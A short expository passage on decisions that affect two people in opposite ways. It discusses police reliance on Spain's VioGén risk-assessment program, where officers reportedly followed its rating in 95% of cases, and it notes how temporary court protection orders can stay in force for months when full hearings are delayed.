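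This simple division does not work when a decision affects two people in opposite ways. Spanish police use a program called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman faces from a violent partner. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed the program's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the program rates the risk as high, a delay may leave the woman in danger, but if officers act at once and the rating is wrong, the partner may face restrictions he does not deserve. If the program rates the risk as low, the woman needs an officer who has time to question the rating.

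Courts in many countries use temporary orders when someone may need protection before a judge has time to consider both sides. A judge can order a person to stay away for a few days on limited evidence, then hold a full hearing before deciding on anything longer. This depends on the hearing taking place on time. If courts are short of judges and keep renewing the temporary order, it can stay in force for months even though a judge spent only minutes on the original decision.
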